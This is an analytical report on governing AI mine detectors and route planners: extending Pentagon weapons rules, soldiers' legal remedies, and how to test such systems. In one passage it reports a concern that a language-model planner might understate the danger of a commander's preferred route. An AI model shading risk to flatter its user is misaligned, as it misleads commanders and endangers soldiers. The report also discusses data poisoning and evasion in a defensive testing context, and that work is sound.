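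A munition that attacks mines could still come under the prohibition on unpredictable weapons. Image detectors can lose much of their accuracy in a new country, and states would have to decide how much variation in accuracy makes a weapon unpredictable. The prohibition on targeting people could also apply if, as Carvelli warned, munitions trained on biased photographs learned to attack only mines with people nearby. Munitions designed to attack objects would then be seeking out people.

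### Proposals to extend the rules

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, contains the most detailed proposal for changing the directive. They argue that officials have neglected decision support on the assumption that it preserves human judgement. In practice, they write, the software shapes the options before a commander sees them. They also warn that weak safeguards endanger American and allied troops as well as civilians.

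They would amend Directive 3000.09 in four ways:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force.
- Human operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.
- The software would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.
- Lawyers would have to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare".

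Their description of decision support covers tools that turn large amounts of data into recommendations for military decision-makers, which is broad enough to include a route planner. But the first two duties, which are the strictest, apply only to targets and lethal force, and the worked example is an analyst who chooses a target and a munition. Those two duties would therefore not cover the platoon's map.

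Their list of possible failures applies more easily to decision support. An enemy who corrupted the training data could make a detector miss one type of mine. A planner built on a general-purpose language model might understate the danger of the route a commander seemed to prefer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, which is some reason to test for them. A small image detector does not converse with the commander, so it cannot adjust its output to his preferences in the same way.

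CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different change. Software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. The platoon's detector might then count as part of a weapon if it sent mine positions to Carvelli's munitions, but it would not if it sent the same positions to thirty soldiers on foot, although an error in that case would endanger more people.

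SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has asked whether decision support needs a process separate from the one on autonomous weapons. A separate process could start from the harm an error causes, so states would not first have to decide whether a map is a weapon. But it would need its own mandate, and states have already spent more than ten years on the existing talks.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend legal review of decision-support systems, which Assaad and Dorsey have also discussed. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of the weapons it covers.

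Such a review of a program that recommends strikes could assess whether people can use it and still obey the law of war. The review of a mine detector would probably be short, because no law forbids an army to look for mines, so a detector that missed 60% of them could pass as easily as one that missed 5%.

### Which duties would carry over

The directive's practical duties suit a lane map or route planner better than its rules about targets do.

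| Duty for weapons | Equivalent for a lane map or route planner | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Trials on new ground, where testers try to hide mines from the detector | Good |
| Training in the system's limits | Practice on lanes that the AI has wrongly marked clear | Good |
| Understandable controls and status | A map that shows where the camera saw poorly | Good |
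| Limits on time and area | "Clear" labels that expire and apply only to tested terrain | Good |
| Stop or ask the operator when outside those limits | Stop labelling unfamiliar ground and call the engineer | Good, with changes |
| Human judgement over the use of force | Human judgement over exposing soldiers to danger | Needs new wording |
| Operator selects the targets | No close equivalent | Poor |
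| Distinction and proportionality | No close equivalent | Poor |

Time limits would be especially useful on roads, where the enemy can lay new bombs after a search. Once a "clear" label expired, a planner could keep convoys off the road until someone had searched it again.

The ability to stop needs more thought for decision support than for weapons. An operator can call off an attack before the weapon hits anything. An engineer can remove a minefield lane from every screen in a second, but soldiers halfway across also need to know whether to go on, wait or retrace their steps, so designers would have to plan for that message as well as the off switch.

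A targeting rule that requires a person to review every target works poorly for mine detection, because a detector's most dangerous outputs are the places it leaves unmarked. In the invented field, an engineer following such a rule would spend more than 12 hours reviewing the 185 marked segments at four minutes each and find none of the five mines that the detector missed. Those mines are in the 815 "clear" segments, which would take her about 54 hours to review at the same rate.

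Distinction and proportionality are rules about attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who sends his own platoon through a lane is not attacking the platoon, so neither rule determines whether an 11.6% chance of a mine is acceptable.

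An army could write a similar rule that the danger to its soldiers must not be excessive relative to the value of the mission. Commanders are already supposed to make roughly this judgement under risk-management doctrine. Calling it proportionality would suggest a legal test that does not exist.

The requirement for human judgement could extend to decision support if its wording changed from "the use of force" to something like "exposing personnel to lethal risk". It would then apply to the commander's decision to commit the platoon. Like the current wording for weapons, the new wording would not specify how much judgement is appropriate.

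### The case against extension

Decision support is a wide category that includes digital maps, weather forecasts and programs that schedule fuel deliveries, and an error in any of them could contribute to a death. If every such system needed two rounds of approval by senior officials, the officials would either cause delays or approve systems without examining them. The Pentagon already has more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

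Soldiers can also die because a review delays a useful tool. Suppose a force has to cross ten mined lanes a week and a review keeps the invented detector out of use for ten weeks. Crossing blindly, the force would meet a mine in about 88 of those 100 lanes, compared with about 12 if it had the detector. The delay would therefore expose soldiers to mines in about 76 more lanes. If the review led to improvements that cut the risk from 11.6% to 4% a lane, the improved detector would have to be used for about 100 weeks to prevent that many encounters.

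The result is very different if the detector performs as badly as YOLOv12-Small does on unfamiliar ground, leaving a mine in about 76% of lanes. Holding it back for ten weeks would then leave mines in only about 12 more lanes. If the review led the army to replace it with the better detector, the force would make up for those extra lanes in about two weeks.

Both calculations assume that the soldiers would cross the field anyway. If they would otherwise have gone round it, a map that wrongly marks it as clear exposes them to a danger they would have avoided, and delaying the map means only that they spend time on the detour. A reviewer would need to know what the soldiers would do without the software, but the directive does not require this information.

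The Pentagon has tried to limit such delays for counter-drone equipment. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. If tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or limited approval while they finish the paperwork.

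Some of this would suit mine detection. An army could let a unit use a new detector on terrain where it had passed its tests, and keep it off other terrain until it had been tested there. But the memo also exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, and a thermal camera used to find mines is a passive sensor. If the Pentagon limited its safety tests in the same way, the detector would get less scrutiny because it is not a weapon, even though soldiers could die if it missed a mine.

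The objection that the rules would cover too much is convincing against extending the whole directive to all decision support, but weaker against a narrower rule for software whose undetected errors could directly kill the people relying on it. That rule would cover the lane map and a planner that chooses roads through mined areas, but not the fuel schedule. The system-safety standard already sorts software in roughly this way, so the Pentagon could apply the directive's testing, training and interface requirements to those categories without classifying the software as a weapon.

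## What law and policy protect soldiers from their own side's systems?

Suppose a soldier is killed by a mine beside a hedge, in a lane that software had marked clear. International law offers his family very little. If he was British, they may be able to sue the Ministry of Defence over decisions it made long before he entered the lane. If he was American, they almost certainly cannot sue the government, even if its officials knew that the detector worked poorly beside hedges. Governments have made promises about military AI that are broad enough to cover the software's map of the lane, but soldiers cannot enforce them.

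### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict mainly limits what a party to a war may do to its opponents and to people who are not fighting. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and forbids weapons that cause enemy soldiers unnecessary suffering. An officer who sends his own platoon down the more dangerous of two lanes breaks none of these rules. The 1977 First Additional Protocol requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, but does not require them to do the same for their own troops. Responsibility for the risk to those troops falls to national law and the chain of command.

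A few protections apply to soldiers regardless of which side they belong to. After a mine wounds a soldier, the First Geneva Convention requires whichever side has him in its hands to care for him. The ban on recruiting children under 15 also protects them from the force that would recruit them.

Courts have disagreed about whether the law of armed conflict protects members of an armed force or group from violence by their own side. In 2009, the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that it does not. In 2017, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges ruled in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, that rape or sexual slavery of members of one's own force can be a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argued, in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, that a party to a conflict owes its own members humane treatment. These disputes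 are about deliberate abuse, and even on the broader view, relying in good faith on a detector that misses a mine is not a war crime.

### Smith v Ministry of Defence

British law gives soldiers more protection. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the state generally owes the people who work for it the same duties as any other employer. The armed forces kept a special immunity until 1987, when Parliament removed it but let the government revive it if necessary. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires the state to have rules and procedures that protect life, and to take practicable steps when it knows, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone.

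In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered how far these duties apply in war. On 25 March 2003, during the advance on Basra in Iraq, a British tank commander saw hot spots through his thermal sights and thought they might be people moving around a bunker. They were men on top of another British tank. He was disorientated and did not know that their battle group was there. His tank fired two shells, which killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and injured two others.

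Allbutt's widow and the two injured men sued the ministry over what was, in effect, a lack of decision support. They said it should have given the tanks devices that automatically tell friend from foe, and equipment that shows crews where they are and where they are aiming. They also said soldiers needed better training in recognising vehicles.

The other claims concerned Snatch Land Rovers, whose light armour gave little or no protection against roadside bombs. Private Phillip Hewett died in one in 2005, and Private Lee Ellis in another in 2006. Hewett's vehicle had no electronic countermeasures against bombs. Ellis's had them but lacked a new part, which the army fitted to the camp's other Snatches within days of his death. Hewett's mother also complained that the ministry had not sent other vehicles ahead to clear and plan the route.

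The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial, relying partly on combat immunity. According to the official press summary on the National Archives site, this doctrine excludes liability for negligence by people engaged in active operations against the enemy. All seven judges agreed that the soldiers had remained within British jurisdiction under the Convention while in Iraq. A majority of four to three also let the claims go forward, but did not find that the ministry had been negligent. Lord Hope, who wrote for the majority, thought it "far from clear" that the Land Rover claimants could prove a breach of the right to life.

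### Decisions before and during combat

Lord Hope thought liability depended largely on who made a decision, when and under what pressure. Officials who choose equipment or plan training have time to think, so they can owe soldiers a duty of care even if the resulting death happens in battle. People fighting the enemy owe no such duty to their comrades. Courts should also avoid second-guessing high-level choices that are closely tied to policy, such as how to divide the defence budget. In cases between these, judges have to look at the facts and give commanders a lot of latitude.

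He also contrasted operations with training. In a Bulgarian case about a parachute exercise, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state organising dangerous activities must use rules and controls to reduce the risk to "a reasonable minimum". A soldier who tests a detector on an exercise therefore has a better claim to protection than one who relies on it in combat.

Lord Mance, who dissented, doubted that courts could examine the equipment without examining the battle. The tank claimants alleged that an officer responsible for the firing tank had learned about 12 hours earlier where the other tanks were, but had refused to accept the boundaries on their map and told nobody. To decide whether an identification device would have saved the crew, a judge would also have to decide what that officer should have done. Lord Mance compared the case with rulings that the police owe crime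 victims no duty of care, partly because the threat of litigation might make the police work defensively. Those rulings applied even where the police had plenty of time to think.

*The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reports one observer's view that the ruling effectively destroyed combat immunity and might lead soldiers to seek injunctions. This seems exaggerated, given the latitude Lord Hope left to commanders. Lord Mance's practical objection is stronger and would also apply to an AI detector.

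### A detector bought years earlier

No British court appears to have ruled on an AI mine detector. In the hypothetical strike beside the hedge, testers had found that the detector caught 70% of mined segments there, compared with 95% on open grass, but the engineer's screen did not show this. The majority's reasoning suggests different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | When | Likely treatment under *Smith* |
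|---|---|---|
| Ministers pay for one sensor instead of two | Years earlier | Probably a policy choice that courts leave alone |
| Officials approve a screen that omits the hedge figure | Years earlier | Strongest case for a duty of care |
| Trainers never mention hedges | Months earlier | Duty of care likely |
| A unit in the war zone installs a retrained model without testing it | Days earlier | Depends on the facts |
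| The engineer clears the lane after five minutes | During the operation | Combat immunity likely |

The "clear" label appears during the operation, but much of what determines it happens earlier. A detector threshold that an official chose in an office is still an office decision when the program applies it under fire. Automation could therefore open more decisions to review, because officials who buy the software may not have the immunity that probably protects a soldier who misreads the ground in battle.

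The family would still have to show that the mistake caused the death, usually on the balance of probabilities. Suppose they argue that the ministry should have bought a rival detector that finds 80% of mined segments beside hedges. Out of 100 such segments, the platoon's detector misses 30 and the rival misses 20. If all 20 are among the 30, the rival would have caught only 10 of the 30, so it probably would not have saved the soldier. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the rival would have caught about 24 of the 30, and the family could well succeed. They might need tests of both detectors on the same mines to find out how far the errors overlap.

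The missing warning is easier to link to the death because the approval required an independent check beside hedges. If that check finds 95% of mined segments, including those the detector misses, it would probably have found this mine. But the ministry could reply that the engineer had no second sensor and too little time to get one. The court would then have to examine what happened in the field, as Lord Mance warned.

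### The six-year limit

Parliament later limited how long soldiers have to sue, but did not change the test for when the ministry owes them a duty. The *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act* of 2021 stops courts from allowing personal-injury claims against the armed forces more than six years after the relevant date. Previously, judges in England and Wales could extend the usual three-year period without a fixed limit.

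Human rights claims normally have to start within a year. According to *Overview of the Act*, the government's explanatory notes, judges deciding whether to extend that period must pay particular attention to how the operation may have affected people's memories and how a case could affect witnesses' mental health. Saved images and software logs could help a claimant because the court would depend less on soldiers' memories.

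The government's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 guidance* defines overseas operations as those outside the British Islands in which British forces face attack or violent resistance. A training accident in Essex would not count. The guidance also defines the "date of knowledge" as the date a claimant first knows that an injury was significant and due to negligence by an identifiable defendant. An injured soldier who only later learns about the hedge figure could argue that his six years began then. If the ministry never releases the figure, he may not know that he has a case.

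Soldiers can also claim under the Armed Forces Compensation Scheme without proving negligence. The scheme has a seven-year time limit, and it can pay a claim without anyone examining the detector.

### The Feres doctrine

The United States has a much broader bar on claims. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), its Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". The court decided three cases together, none of which involved combat. Rudolph Feres died in a barracks fire that his family blamed on a defective heating plant, and the other two cases concerned army surgery.

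Under this rule, an American sergeant who lost a leg while testing a mine detector in Virginia could not sue the Army, however careless its tests had been, while a British soldier injured in a similar trial in Essex could at least argue negligence. One reason the American court gave was that a separate system pays benefits to injured service members and their families without proof of fault. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged the court to reconsider the rule. In 2019, Congress created a claims process for military medical malpractice, but not for equipment.

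Overturning *Feres* would matter more for the sergeant in Virginia than for the platoon abroad. It would probably not help the platoon, because the statute that allows claims against the government separately excludes claims that arise from wartime combat activities or in a foreign country.

A soldier may still be able to sue the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against design claims. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A vendor might keep this defence if it reported the hedge figure to the government, but would lose it by hiding the figure.

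AI vendors may struggle to meet the first condition. A contract can require a detector to find 95% of mines without specifying how the model distinguishes mines from stones. A vendor of ready-made software could therefore find it harder to use the defence than a company that builds a helicopter hatch to an approved drawing.

### Promises wider than weapons

The international talks on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the lane map, but states have made other commitments that apply to military AI in general. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it. The declaration covers AI that generates recommendations, and calls for rigorous testing and for training that reduces automation bias. NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing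 within well-defined uses and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, has produced a more detailed text. The second summit's Blueprint for Action, from Seoul in 2024, was "light on how to operationalize" its actions, according to Just Security. REAIM (2026) responded with *Pathways to Action* at its February summit in A Coruña, Spain. *Pathways to Action* states that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and that the amount of human involvement should take account of factors including training and fatigue. It also asks states to involve relevant personnel in development and testing, approve systems for defined uses and keep a way to report incidents. All of these measures would help the platoon.

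Yet *Pathways* mentions danger to personnel only as something AI can reduce. The risks it lists at the start are miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. A state whose detector gets its own soldiers killed may have ignored the advice on testing, but the text does not name that harm.

Support for REAIM has also fallen. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, while more than 60 countries had backed the Seoul text. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that this was the first REAIM outcome that neither China nor the United States endorsed, and that it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

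A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on military AI asked for states' views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which could include decision support, according to United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee. A follow-up resolution passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, this time with the United States among the opponents, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

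The follow-up led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many warned about escalation, civilian casualties and breaches of humanitarian law. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges. They reached no consensus, and Russia opposed any binding measure. In the autumn, the UN adopted the Korean-Dutch resolution for a third year, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

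| Commitment | Decision support | Harm to one's own forces | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Covered | Not expressly | No |
| NATO principles | Covered by the general term "AI applications" | Not expressly | No |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* | Named | Only as a danger AI can reduce | No |
| UN resolutions | Within their scope | Not among the main risks listed in 2024 | No |

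The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the platoon's detector. If a charity later used the same detector to clear farmland in the EU, the exclusion would no longer apply. Civilian deminers might then have legal protection that the soldiers lacked, provided the detector fell into one of the Act's regulated categories.

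### American defence policy in 2026

Since American soldiers can rarely sue, they depend more on the Pentagon's own rules. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply both in and outside combat, so they are broad enough to cover an AI mine detector, but a soldier cannot use them to claim damages.

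Policy in 2026 has put more emphasis on speed. In a January AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. He also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He may be right about delay when a detector works well on the ground where soldiers will use it. But many of the safeguards for the lane map, including the system-safety standard and the rules on who may accept a risk, come largely from internal policy, which officials can waive or rewrite without asking Congress. President Trump's June order called for AI that respects the chain of command, but this does not necessarily protect the soldiers at the bottom of it.

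### Who can enforce what

| Protection | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| British negligence claim | Injured soldiers and bereaved families | Combat immunity, and six years for overseas operations |
| British human rights claim | Injured soldiers and bereaved families | Usually one year, with wide latitude for commanders |
| British inquest | A coroner, with the family taking part | Awards no damages |
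| British workplace safety law | The Health and Safety Executive | Can censure the ministry but not prosecute it |
| American claim against a manufacturer | Injured soldiers and bereaved families | Contractor defence |
| Testing and risk-acceptance rules | Officials and commanders | Soldiers cannot enforce them |
| International promises on military AI | Other governments, by political pressure | No court can enforce them |

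An inquest may be the most useful of these for the next platoon. Lord Hope wrote that failures to provide equipment and mistakes due to bad planning should not be immune from scrutiny when soldiers die. A coroner could therefore ask why the screen did not show the hedge figure, even if the family never sued or had run out of time to do so.

An American family has no equivalent right to make the Pentagon explain the screen in court. The military may investigate and Congress can demand answers, but the family cannot require either to do so. If the vendor falsified its test results, the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, could sue the vendor under the False Claims Act. Any damages would go to the Treasury and the whistleblower, not to the dead soldier's family. If the vendor reported the weakness honestly and officials left it in an annex, that kind of suit would not be available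 either.

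## What must testing show before troops rely on the system?

Soldiers who cannot sue over a bad detector depend mostly on testing done before they use it. Testers have to find out how often the platoon's lane map will lead people onto a mine. They need many mines to measure this, because a good detector seldom misses one. They also need engineers to use the map under realistic conditions, and a way to notice if the map gets worse after the army starts using it.

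### How many mines a test needs

If a detector misses a share m of all mines, the chance that it finds n test mines in a row is (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of finding 299 in a row is just under 5%. Testers who see a detector find all 299 can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. If they allow a miss or two, they need more mines:

| Miss rate to rule out | Mines needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
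|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The acceptable miss rate depends on how much risk the commander will accept. In the hypothetical field, where 10% of segments hold a mine, keeping the chance of a mine remaining in a 20-segment lane to 5% requires a miss rate of about 2%. A miss rate of 1% would leave a mine in about 2.4% of lanes.

A good detector can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 299 mines. A fairer trial uses more mines and allows a few misses.

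These numbers apply to one kind of mine in one setting. Four terrains, three mine types and two burial depths make 24 combinations, and testing each with 299 mines takes 7,176 mines. If testers instead spread 288 mines across all 24, each combination gets 12. A detector that finds all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to 22% for that combination. An army that cannot afford thousands of test mines can approve the detector for fewer combinations.

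Dstl's British trial used "dozens" of replica munitions. If there were 60 and the operators and AI found them all, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 5%, and only for similar munitions on similar ground. Replicas may also differ from real mines in surface, weight or how they hold heat. Lekhak and colleagues found every detector less accurate in a new country, so a perfect score on a home range is weak evidence that a detector will work as well on a new front. A unit could get better evidence by laying 59 inert mines on safe ground near the front and checking whether the detector finds them all.

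### American guidance on testing AI

The Pentagon's rules for testing AI cover more decision support than its rules for autonomous weapons do. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests, which check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons, so it probably covers the lane detector. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it would not cover a planner trained by reinforcement learning, as the Virginia team's program was in the simulated minefield.

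The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion text on testing during development, treats planners that follow only human-written rules as ordinary software. It focuses on machine learning because learned models can be more sensitive to small changes in their input and can fail more badly in the worst cases. This first edition leaves fuller coverage of safety engineering to later ones.

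The manual's most useful rule for mine detection requires testers to keep a separate set of test examples that the developers never see. The set has to represent real operations, include conditions unlike the training data and grow over time. Without this rule, developers could tune a detector to the test range but leave it no better elsewhere.

The manual also calls for several measures of performance, including accuracy and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and recall is another name for the detection rate. In a field where 10 of 1,000 segments are mined, software that labels every segment clear has zero recall but is 99% accurate, so it would pass a test whose only requirement was 99% accuracy.

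### Decoys, altered mines and jammed links

The sample-size calculation assumes that test mines are a random draw from the mines soldiers will meet, but an enemy can choose where to lay them. Suppose a detector misses 10% of mines in one of ten settings and none in the other nine. Its average miss rate across the settings is 1%, but if the enemy learns of the weak setting and lays every mine there, soldiers face a miss rate of 10%. Testers should report the miss rate in the worst setting as well as the average.

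Decoys add false alarms. If they cause the hypothetical detector to mark 40% of empty segments instead of 10%, the number of marked segments rises from 185 to 455. Reading them all at four minutes each would take about 30 hours. The chance of a mine in a remaining lane also rises, from 11.6% to about 17%, because the five missed mines are now among fewer "clear" segments. An enemy could also place decoys to steer troops towards ground he has chosen.

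The system misses more mines when their appearance has been altered, and nothing on the map shows this. To measure this, a separate team could alter some inert mines without telling the developers, and testers could report the results for those mines separately.

False position data can make the map show correct detections in the wrong place. Soldiers can check that a landmark such as a gatepost appears where it should before they use the map. Testers can feed in wrong positions to see whether anyone notices. A jammed link is dangerous if missing images leave the map blank, because blank ground also means the detector found nothing. The screen should show when the last data arrived and which ground the data cover.

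The Department of Defense manual requires tests of how well a system survives attack to include data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test a model) and evasion (deceiving a working model). For a mine detector, these tests should measure how many more mines the detector misses under attack, as well as whether the software keeps running.

### What to do with unfamiliar ground

The detector should stop labelling ground as clear when its images look unlike its training data. The map could show those segments in grey as "not searched" and give the reason, such as snow or burnt grass. The map should keep any suspected mines already marked, and the planner should not offer a route through the grey area until an engineer enters the result of another search.

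Suppose a fifth of the invented field is burnt, and the detector finds 40% of mines there but 95% elsewhere. If the 100 mines are spread evenly, it misses 12 on the burnt ground and 4 on the rest. If the software withheld the "clear" label from the burnt fifth, the ground that the platoon might trust would contain 4 missed mines instead of 16.

Software that checks for unfamiliar images makes mistakes too. If it recognised only half of the burnt segments as unfamiliar, about six of those twelve mines would still be in ground marked "clear". If it greyed out half of every ordinary field, engineers would soon look for a way to switch it off. A test therefore has to include both familiar and unfamiliar ground, and count how often the software wrongly flags the first and misses the second.

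### Testing the engineer and the software together

Testers need to measure how many of the detector's misses the engineer catches, as well as how the detector performs alone. Singh and Szajnfarber argue that testers should examine the person and the AI as one system, because changing only the human's role altered the results of their simulations. Those simulations used programmed rules in place of people, so the trial must include real engineers.

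*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for a test system that would assess whether people and AI together get better results than either alone. The system would also measure workload, simulate stress and failing networks, and attack the models automatically. Comparing teams with people or AI alone is useful but can take many trials. If engineers alone put 5% of routes over a mine and engineers with AI put 2.5% there, testers would need roughly 700 routes per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

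Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should assess, among other abilities, whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The most direct way to test this with the platoon's engineer is to mix lanes where the detector actually missed a mine with safe ones, without telling her which are which. Testers should give her the five minutes she would have in the field and run the test at the end of a long shift.

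Planted errors have to be fairly rare. An engineer who finds one in every second lane will distrust every lane, and she will score better than she would in war. She also knows that nobody will die in a test, so even a careful trial may overstate how many errors she would catch in war. Fear could make her more attentive there, but an army should not count on that.

### A trial of one route planner

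Suppose an army wants to approve a planner that draws a route for a platoon on foot, using the drone detector's map. An engineer accepts or changes the route, and the company commander accepts up to a 5% chance of a mine on it. The army seeks approval only for open grassland and four types of surface mine. Before the trial, the testers publish these pass marks:

| Test | Size | Pass mark | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
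|---|---|---|---|
| Final routes, after the engineer's check | 124, each on a fresh layout of inert mines | No more than 2 pass within a metre of a mine | Fewer than 5% of routes do |
| Planted errors | 60, five for each of 12 engineers | Engineers catch at least 37 | They catch more than half |
| Unfamiliar ground | 93 scenes | Planner withholds a route in at least 92 | It does so more than 95% of the time |
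| Lost links and false positions | 59 runs | A warning within a minute every time | It warns more than 95% of the time |
| Speed | The same 124 layouts, with and without the planner | Typical time falls by at least half | Not a test of safety |

The first row matters most because it measures the danger to the platoon. A team whose true rate is 1% would pass about 87% of the time, while one whose true rate is 5% would pass about one time in 20. Each layout has to be new, because ten routes across the same minefield could all go wrong for the same reason.

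In the second row, each engineer checks 100 routes at five minutes per route, which takes more than eight hours. Testers place two of each engineer's five planted errors in the last two hours. If the engineers catch 25 of the first 36 errors but only 12 of the last 24, they pass with exactly 37, but the lower catch rate late in the shift gives the army reason to shorten shifts. The confidence figure treats the 60 errors as independent, but one engineer may make the same mistake five times, so results from more engineers would be better evidence.

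The planner should also offer a usable route on most ordinary grassland, because a planner that never offered a route could pass the third row. The testers could require a route in at least 90% of the 124 layouts.

Publishing the pass marks in advance prevents a sponsor from lowering them to suit the result. If five of the 124 routes (4%) passed too close to a mine, someone might call that a success, although the true rate could be as high as about 8%. If the planner fails, its developers can fix it and try again, but the testers then need new layouts. A pass would not show how well the planner works in woods or snow, or with buried mines.

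### After a model is retrained

Fast retraining, such as the six-day cycle that Domino Data Lab reports for Project AMMO, makes some of these results out of date:

| Earlier result | After retraining for a new mine |
|---|---|
| What the camera can see from a given height | Still holds |
| Whether the screen warns about a lost link | Still holds if the rest of the software is unchanged |
| Miss and false-alarm rates | Rerun for old and new mines |
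| Threshold and confidence scores | Reset and recheck |
| Which of the model's misses the engineer catches | Rerun with people |

Adding even a few images of one new mine to the training data may change how the model identifies the old ones. The Department of Defense manual warns that the same training data can produce a different model each time it is used. Developers may also shrink a model to fit on a drone, so testers have to run the version the drone will carry.

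Computers can quickly rerun the model on thousands of stored images, and the planted-error test takes 12 engineers one long shift, so both could fit into a six-day cycle. Testing the model on the new mine is harder, because testers need enough examples to measure a miss rate. A navy that has recovered three cannot rule out even a 50% miss rate for that type.

A bad version can also pass by luck if testing is repeated. A detector with a 1% miss rate has a 5% chance of finding all 299 test mines. If a developer submits 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Testers should limit the number of attempts or add new mines for each one.

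American policy does not consistently support such repeated testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that policies for software and urgent purchases included some elements of repeated testing with early user feedback, but that policies for major weapons programmes largely lacked them. The Navy rejected a recommendation to make continuing user input a formal part of its test plans, saying that existing policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators.

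If a new version goes wrong, units need a quick way to stop using it. The manual calls for a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The earlier version may not recognise the new mine, and in that case the safer mode is a manual search. The person monitoring the model can suspend it, but only the testers should be able to return it to use, since a unit under pressure may be too eager to switch it back on.

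### Monitoring in the field

Once the detector is in use, its record can make it look much more accurate than it is. Clearance teams usually search only the ground it has marked, so in the invented field they would find the 95 mines it marked and none of the five it missed. A detector that found only 40 of the 100 mines would also have no known misses until somebody stepped on one of the other 60.

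Rechecking some "clear" segments with robot vehicles corrects this if the unit chooses the segments at random. Suppose the unit rechecks 50 segments and suspends the detector if it finds two mines. If the recheck finds every mine, there is about a 4% chance of suspending a detector that works as advertised, and about an 87% chance of suspending one whose detection rate has fallen to 40%. After finding a single mine, the unit could recheck another 50 segments before deciding. If it suspends the detector, engineers would go back to manual search until testers have found the cause.

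Testers can estimate the AI's detection rate by having a clearance team search a whole area without seeing the AI's map, then comparing the team's finds with the map. If the team finds 50 mines and the AI had marked 45 of them, the estimate is 90%. This works even if the team misses some mines, as long as it does not tend to miss the same ones as the AI. If both tend to miss plastic mines, for example, the true rate is lower than the estimate.

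Near misses are also useful evidence. Besides reporting any mine found in "clear" ground, units should log every case where an engineer overrode a label, a lane stayed on the screen after the link failed, or a platoon turned back. Soldiers will report more near misses if they are not punished for doing so.

Some changes in a detector's output are visible before anyone finds a missed mine. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to help detect "data drift", in which the data a model receives gradually change. The hypothetical detector normally marks 18.5% of segments. If its detection rate fell to 40%, it would mark 13%. But it would also mark about 13% if the enemy had laid fewer mines, so a drop in the share of marked segments should prompt rechecks before anyone decides what caused it.

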